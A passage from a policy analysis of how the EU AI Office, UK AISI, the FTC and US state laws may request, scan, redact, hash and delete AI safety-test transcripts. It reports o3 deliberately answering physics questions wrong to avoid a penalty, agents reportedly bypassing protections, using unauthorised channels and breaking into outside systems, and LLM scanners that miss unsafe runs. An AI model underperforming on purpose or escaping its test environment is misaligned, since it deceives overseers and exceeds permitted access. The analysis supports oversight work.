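Grading old transcripts again can introduce errors. Liu regraded transcripts from τ²-bench, a related customer service test. Revised criteria changed 77 of 800 results, some in each direction, and reversed the order of two models. In another case, the software did not recognise the agent's name in four files, so it replayed their tests without some of the necessary tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed a result without a warning. To avoid such errors, the office needs a copy of the original grader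 and should first confirm that it reproduces the original scores.

### Measuring how much data is necessary

These comparisons suggest that the office could make strict necessity less a matter of opinion by reducing the file step by step and seeing when its conclusion changes. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) gives an early account of this approach for recommendation and personalised search systems, which collect people's clicks and ratings to improve the service.

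They suggested tying the purpose to a measurable improvement in performance. An organisation would choose a measure, decide how to obtain its value, and decide whether to average it over all users or calculate it for each person. It could then stop collecting data when more data no longer improved the result. They cited research in several fields where each extra batch of data brought a smaller gain than the one before.

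Part of this applies to safety tests. With 31 unsafe runs in 1,000, the range for the underlying rate is 2.2% to 4.4%. With 8 in 250, it would be about 1.6% to 6.2%, twice as wide. If the office would act on any rate above 1%, 250 runs are enough, because the whole range is above that level. If it would act only above 2%, it needs closer to 1,000. The AI Act sets no such threshold for this kind of behaviour, so the office would have to choose one and record its reasons before it saw the results. Otherwise the provider could say that the office picked the threshold to justify the data it wanted.

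Biega and Finck acknowledged that different measures of performance often disagree, and that someone has to predict what a piece of data will add before collecting it. An organisation with a poor prediction method might therefore be able to justify collecting more. They also pointed out that the adequacy requirement can oblige an organisation to process more data, for example when a system is inaccurate for people who are underrepresented in its data.

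The method does not carry over to rare and severe events. Some of the data reduction techniques that Biega and Finck list remove outliers, which are often noise in a recommendation system but may be the main finding in a safety file. If 30 unsafe runs involve deleted test files and one gives a working explanation of how to make a nerve agent, removing that one changes the rate of unsafe runs from 3.1% to 3.0%. A measure based on averages would show almost no loss. Another of their suggestions, keeping only the highest and lowest ratings, suits this case better because it preserves the extremes.

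The office can therefore keep as many runs of common behaviour as its decision requires, but it should keep every instance of severe behaviour it finds, although this will not help it find those instances.

### Sampling and scanning

Random samples often miss single events. If one of the 969 runs marked safe contains the nerve agent explanation, a sample of 100 would miss it 90% of the time and a sample of 300 would miss it 69% of the time. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person who reads about 75 transcripts and finds no problem can rule out a problem rate of 5% or more. By the same formula, ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,700 transcripts, several times as many as the provider has.

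The office could have an AI model scan all 1,000 transcripts on the provider's computers, or in a secure enclave, and copy only those that a person then confirms are relevant. Mohl and colleagues compared scanners of this kind with human graders on several public tests. Their scanner for leaked answers, based on GPT-5.4, flagged 70% of the cases that people confirmed and correctly cleared 84% of the rest.

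At those rates, a scanner looking for unsafe behaviour in the invented file would flag about 11 of the 16 missed runs, along with about 150 harmless ones. The office's staff would read roughly 160 transcripts to find 11 unsafe runs, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about three. This method requires an AI model to process every transcript, including any personal data in it.

The scanner would still miss a single severe run three times in ten, and other scanners did much worse. One based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the confirmed tool failures, but with so few confirmed cases, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 46%. The scanners also found some flaws that human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided.

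The office should therefore keep a random sample even if it scans everything. The scanner finds more unsafe runs, but the office cannot tell from the flagged runs how many the scanner missed. It can estimate that number from a sample chosen independently of the scanner's results. Keeping the 31 transcripts reported as unsafe and 300 random ones would leave it with 331, about a third of the file, plus any others the scanner flagged.

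### What redaction removes

Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to the people in those 331 transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend redaction, with access only for independent evaluators, to address developers' worries about privacy and trade secrets. But the details that identify a person sometimes also show why an answer was dangerous.

A user might tell the model that she takes a blood thinner and ask what to do about a headache. If the model recommends aspirin, the answer is unsafe, because taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. If the office removes her medical details, the record shows only that the model recommended aspirin for a headache, which looks harmless. The office could instead replace the drug's name and dose with "takes a blood-thinning drug" and remove her age, job and town.

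Software that replaces every email address with the same word causes a similar problem. If a user asks the model to send a payroll file to the finance director and the model sends it to someone outside the company, the office can still see the mistake when each address has been replaced with its own code. Redaction software may also remove things that only look like personal data or passwords. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers, and if the software deletes that string, nobody can check whether the model succeeded.

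A provider may also ask to remove the model's written reasoning, in this case because it could help competitors copy the model. Removing it would be a serious loss. The think tank IAPS points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading this text. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for good results on physics questions, so it should answer some of them wrongly. Without the reasoning, the office would see only the wrong answers and might conclude that the model was bad at physics.

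Redaction can also break the grading software. The τ²-bench scores collapsed because the program relied on an agent's name that it failed to recognise, and a regulator that replaced names with codes could cause the same failure. The office should grade a sample of transcripts in both the original and redacted versions, and investigate every difference, before it deletes the originals. It should also list the kinds of detail it removed, so that later readers don't mistake a redaction for something the model left out.

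### Leaving the originals with the provider

Instead of copying the other 669 transcripts, the office can leave the originals with the provider and keep a cryptographic hash of each. A hash made with SHA-256, a common method, is only 64 characters long. If the provider produces a transcript three years later and its hash matches, the office and the court can be confident that it is the same file.

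The provider should hand over the hashes of all 1,000 transcripts before the office says which ones it will read. If the office announced its sample first, the provider could falsify only those transcripts. Once the office has the hashes, any transcript changed later would not match its hash, so the provider would have to falsify transcripts before knowing which ones the office would read.

A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, but not that the file was originally truthful or complete, so the office still needs to do its own reading and testing. A harmless change can also cause a mismatch. If the provider moves its records to a new system that stores dates differently, none of the hashes will match even though the conversations have not changed. The provider should therefore preserve the exact files and make separate copies for everyday use.

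Hashes are not always anonymous. Nobody could guess a 50-page transcript from its hash, but if the office hashed a short record such as "Participant 117, completed the task", someone could hash every likely combination of participant and result until one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, as long as the random numbers stay secret.

The greatest weakness is that a hash cannot restore a lost file. The office cannot order a model provider to retain records, so it would need the provider to commit in writing to keep named files for a set period and report any loss. Even then, the provider might go bankrupt or sell the model, or its staff might delete the files by mistake.

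The office could at least detect lost or altered files early by asking once a year to see 60 randomly chosen files and checking their hashes, without keeping copies. If the provider had lost or altered 50 of the 1,000 files, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it had lost only one, the check would miss it 94% of the time.

A provider that lost its own transcripts would have a weak basis for complaining in court that it could not use them in its defence. The Solvay case was different because the Commission had lost its own file. But the Commission has to prove the infringement, and a judge may not accept that a missing transcript was unsafe just because the provider failed to keep it. The office can therefore leave a transcript with the provider only if losing it would not change the office's conclusion.

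## The same task under British and American law

EU law lets the AI Office demand evidence but restricts what it may request, reuse and keep. Britain applies similar rules to personal data, but its testers cannot demand evidence. In the United States, federal agencies can demand a great deal of evidence during an investigation and face few data protection limits, while state laws on the most capable models mostly produce summaries.

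### Testing by agreement in Britain

AISI is part of the UK Cabinet Office. Its mission, according to the government page *AI Security Institute*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is a research body, so it cannot fine a company, order it to hand over a transcript or stop it releasing a model. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

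In the illustrative file, AISI could ask for all 1,000 agent transcripts in its first letter without showing that it needs each one, but the provider could lawfully refuse to send any. AISI's access therefore depends on its relationship with the company.

The government has been reluctant to change this. Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called for a regulator that could compel access to models (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds has argued that Britain could lose access to models developed abroad if it forced companies to accept independent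 testing (Nation.Cymru, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may give ministers some powers through a clause on AI that the government added in October 2026, but two commentators describe the clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, backed by sanctions. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent, with near misses reported voluntarily if at all. On Miller's account, the clause would help investigators after an accident but would not give AISI routine test records. Neither commentator describes a new power for AISI. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed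 separate amendments on that subject, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

### What the 2025 Act changed

AISI has no statute of its own, but it is bound by the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. A privacy notice for job applicants from AISI (2024) named its parent department at the time as the controller. The institute has since moved, so the controller is now presumably the Cabinet Office. Data minimisation, purpose limitation and storage limitation apply to the testers' names and the users' conversations much as they do in the EU.

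Britain has no equivalent of Article 78(2) of the AI Act, so no strict necessity test covers the 300 pages of model documentation. The company has to protect the documentation through its agreement with AISI and the general law of confidence. The Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets the public request government documents, has exemptions for information received in confidence and for commercial interests.

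The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the purpose limitation rules, moving the five compatibility factors into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR and adding a list of reuses that count as compatible without weighing those factors. The list includes research, archiving in the public interest and statistics, if the organisation applies the required safeguards. It also covers reuse to comply with the data protection principles, and the purposes in a new Annex 2. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains in its guidance *Principle (b)* that Annex 2 includes protecting public security, responding to emergencies, and detecting or investigating crime.

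The research exception is the most useful one for AISI, but it changes little because EU law has a similar one. AISI could reuse coded records from one novice trial to design the next, as long as it did not use them to make decisions about individual participants.

The crime condition makes a larger difference. When the AI Office found a conversation about a payroll theft, most of the five factors counted against sending it to the police. AISI could treat the disclosure as compatible without weighing those factors. However, under the Act, compatibility alone does not make processing lawful, so AISI would still need a lawful basis for the disclosure and a separate condition for using data about criminal offences.

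The Act also makes it easier for companies to answer AISI's requests. RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* (2026) reports that *Lawfulness of processing*, the schedule that sets out the new "recognised legitimate interests", took effect on 5 February 2026, along with most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions. A company may now disclose personal data to a public body that confirms it needs the data for its public task. ICO's *Schedules* (2025) explains that the company does not have to decide whether the body really needs it. A matching condition in Annex 2 satisfies purpose limitation if the request also serves an important objective such as public security.

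A company that declines to share user conversations can therefore no longer convincingly claim that British privacy law prevents disclosure, unless the conversations contain health information. But the new rule permits disclosure and does not require it. Because the company no longer has to question AISI's request, AISI's own judgement of what it needs becomes the main safeguard for the people whose conversations are shared.

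### The regulator's questions about agent testing

In October 2026 the ICO said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent testing and deployment of AI agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and entered outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The ICO has asked developers and their testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place.

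During the summer the ICO was only monitoring the incidents, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. Its enquiries go further, but it has not called them a formal investigation, the term it uses for its work on xAI's Grok. At the time of the announcement, the enquiries were still under way and the ICO had not accused AISI of breaking the law.

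The enquiries matter for evaluation data because an agent can collect personal data that nobody requested. If an agent breaks into a live website during a test and copies a customer list, the list ends up in the transcript. The organisation running the test then has to secure real people's details and decide how long to keep them. It should not delete the transcript, which is the best evidence of how the agent escaped, but it could replace the customers' details with codes and keep the sequence of commands.

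A safety tester therefore needs to plan for personal data even when every scenario is fictional, mainly by limiting what the agent can access during the test.

### Losing access in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access.

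Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

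Data protection does not appear to have played a part. The stated reason for the White House request was that American authorities wanted to make sure US-made models were secure before partners received them. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision on Mythos 5.1, but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. An exclusion that covered every foreign organisation is hard to attribute to British privacy law. That month, Anthropic also gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, which is subject to equally strict data protection rules.

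The episode fits American export policy better. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

AISI regained at least some access without any change in data protection law. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He did not list the others. The Indian Express reported that, when asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

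These events weaken Reynolds's argument, because Britain lost access without passing any law. They do not refute it, because a British law could still have made the companies more cautious. A power to compel testing would also have exposed them to conflicting demands from two governments, as the EU's rules can.

### American federal law

The United States has no general law that applies data minimisation, purpose limitation and storage limitation to everyone who handles personal data. The closest rule for federal agencies is in the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets an agency keep in its records only information about an individual that is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose that a statute or presidential order requires it to accomplish.

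This resembles data minimisation, but it applies to much less of the file. The Act mainly covers a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name or another personal identifier. In *Henke* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the agency must retrieve records by name in practice, not merely be able to. A federal agency that filed the 1,000 transcripts by run number would probably not create a system of records, even if some transcripts contained a patient's name and diagnosis. A list of testers that it regularly searched by name would count.

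The Act also protects mainly American citizens and permanent residents, so a French user in the incident report would have few rights under it. Agencies can exempt law enforcement files from the "relevant and necessary" rule, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, has exempted its nonpublic investigation files.

The Act's restrictions on sharing the files it still covers resemble purpose limitation. An agency generally needs the person's written consent or a statutory exception to share them. One exception allows a "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the information.

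Federal law limits requests in other ways. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could demand information if the inquiry was within its authority, the demand was not too indefinite, and the information was "reasonably relevant", which is a much looser test than strict necessity. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more companies, unless it is investigating specific companies. An American agency sending the AI Office's August 2026 questions to about 30 companies as a general survey would have had to publish them for comment first.

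### Records an agency may not destroy

The Federal Records Act takes the opposite approach to deletion from the EU. An agency must preserve adequate records of its decisions, and it may destroy them only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States. Records include documents an agency receives from a company, if they are worth preserving as evidence of the agency's work. An official who wilfully destroys federal records can go to prison.

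Most schedules under the Act set a date for destroying records. Duplicates kept only for convenience are not records, so an agency could delete a copy of the transcripts that it made for grading. Otherwise, an American official has to keep a transcript unless a schedule allows its deletion, whereas an EU official has to delete it unless there is a reason to keep it.

Trade secret law restricts publication, so it does not force an early deletion either. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential if the company usually and actually keeps it private, at least where the government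 has promised privacy. The company need not show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Test transcripts and descriptions of safeguards would generally qualify.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News. The agency had opened an investigation that summer into possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

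The investigation could produce better evidence than any American AI safety law. If a company told customers that its agents stayed within their instructions, records of tests in which the agents went beyond those instructions would be relevant to whether the company had misled its customers. The FTC could then seek item-level results, transcripts and staff emails. Reports of the subpoenas do not show whether the FTC asked for raw test records.

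A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC cannot fine it directly and must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. But a company that destroys documents to obstruct a federal investigation commits a serious crime. For the FTC, this partly fills a gap that the AI Office faces because it cannot order model providers to retain their records.

Once the FTC has the documents, its statute shields them from public-records requests. The FTC may share them with other federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. After the case closes, or if no case follows within a reasonable time, a company can ask the FTC to return documents that did not become evidence. The FTC normally keeps the copies it made, and its rules require staff to follow the Federal Records Act when they dispose of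 what remains.

These powers exist to protect consumers, so the FTC needs a possible unfair or deceptive practice to investigate. It could not use them to check whether a model can help make pathogens simply because nobody else had checked. Government testing of frontier models relies on cooperation in the United States too. LBC reports that the Trump administration's framework for testing models' cybersecurity abilities is voluntary.

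The duty to preserve records might even lead companies to share less voluntarily. A company that gives AISI a copy of a transcript can negotiate when the institute will delete it. An American agency cannot promise to destroy a federal record before the record's retention schedule allows, so a cautious company might let the agency read transcripts under supervision instead of handing over copies.

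### What the state laws bring in

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

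All developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, but the law does not require a transcript. The definition of an incident is narrow, so a developer might not have to report a model that broke into a payroll system. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count under a separate heading.

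Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public-records law. State officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

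New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state, publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The amended act largely follows California law on redaction, keeping the unredacted text for five years, and exempting reports from public-records requests.

The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have produced much better evidence. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amendments that brought the act closer to California's law replaced that requirement.

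Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is similar to the other two laws. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could compare a company's published summary with the underlying scores and transcripts. The check's value to the public will depend on how much the auditor can see and whether anyone keeps the working papers, because the state could not recheck the grading from a signed conclusion alone.

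### Whether American regulators can keep better evidence

American law lets regulators keep evidence longer. A federal agency that obtained all 1,000 transcripts could generally keep them after closing its case, and could use them years later to regrade an old model against its successor. The AI Office would have to delete most of them once its own case closed. The difference is smaller while a case is open, because the AI Office can also keep what it needs until the last appeal is over.

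A regulator's right to keep evidence has little value if the regulator never receives any. Under SB 53, California might learn that a developer's tests found unsafe behaviour in 3.1% of runs, but it would have no item-level results to check that figure against and no transcripts in which to find the 16 unsafe runs that the grader missed. The duty to keep records for five years does not solve this, because it covers only information the developer redacted from its published documents. A developer that wrote a short summary and redacted nothing would not have to keep anything under that rule.

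California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can issue subpoenas in an investigation and might also obtain evidence from the FTC. But officials usually need a reason to investigate, and a summary that shows no problems doesn't provide one. The EU's AI Office can request the scores to check compliance, even if no one suspects a problem.

The claim is therefore true of the FTC and similar federal investigators, who can demand raw records and keep them, but mostly false of the state AI laws. A regulator can judge a model better from 331 well-chosen transcripts that it must eventually delete than from a permanent archive of summaries.

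| Question | EU (AI Office, general-purpose models) | UK (AISI) | US federal (FTC) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may it ask for? | Information strictly necessary to assess risk and use its powers | Anything, but the company may refuse; personal data must be necessary | Anything reasonably relevant to an investigation within its authority | Published documents, summaries and incident reports; more by subpoena in an investigation |
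| May it reuse the material? | Compatible purposes for personal data; probably only the stated purpose for company information as evidence | Compatible purposes for personal data, with research and crime on the approved list; company information as agreed | Yes, for law enforcement, with confidentiality duties | SB 53 sets no general limit on reuse |
| May it share the material? | Only through specific routes in the AI Act, or with another legal basis | With a lawful basis for personal data, and as agreed with the company | With law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality | With the governor, legislature, federal government and state agencies, after considering the risks |
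| When must it delete? | When it no longer needs the data for the original purpose | When it no longer needs personal data, with longer periods for research; otherwise as agreed and under public-records rules | Only when an approved schedule allows; companies can ask for unused originals back | SB 53 sets no date |
| Who has a duty to keep records? | Providers outside the EU, through their representatives, keep documentation for ten years; signatories of the code promise similar periods | The government keeps records selected for the national archives; developers have no specific duty to keep test records | The agency, under the Federal Records Act; companies may not destroy evidence to obstruct an investigation | Developers keep redacted information for five years |
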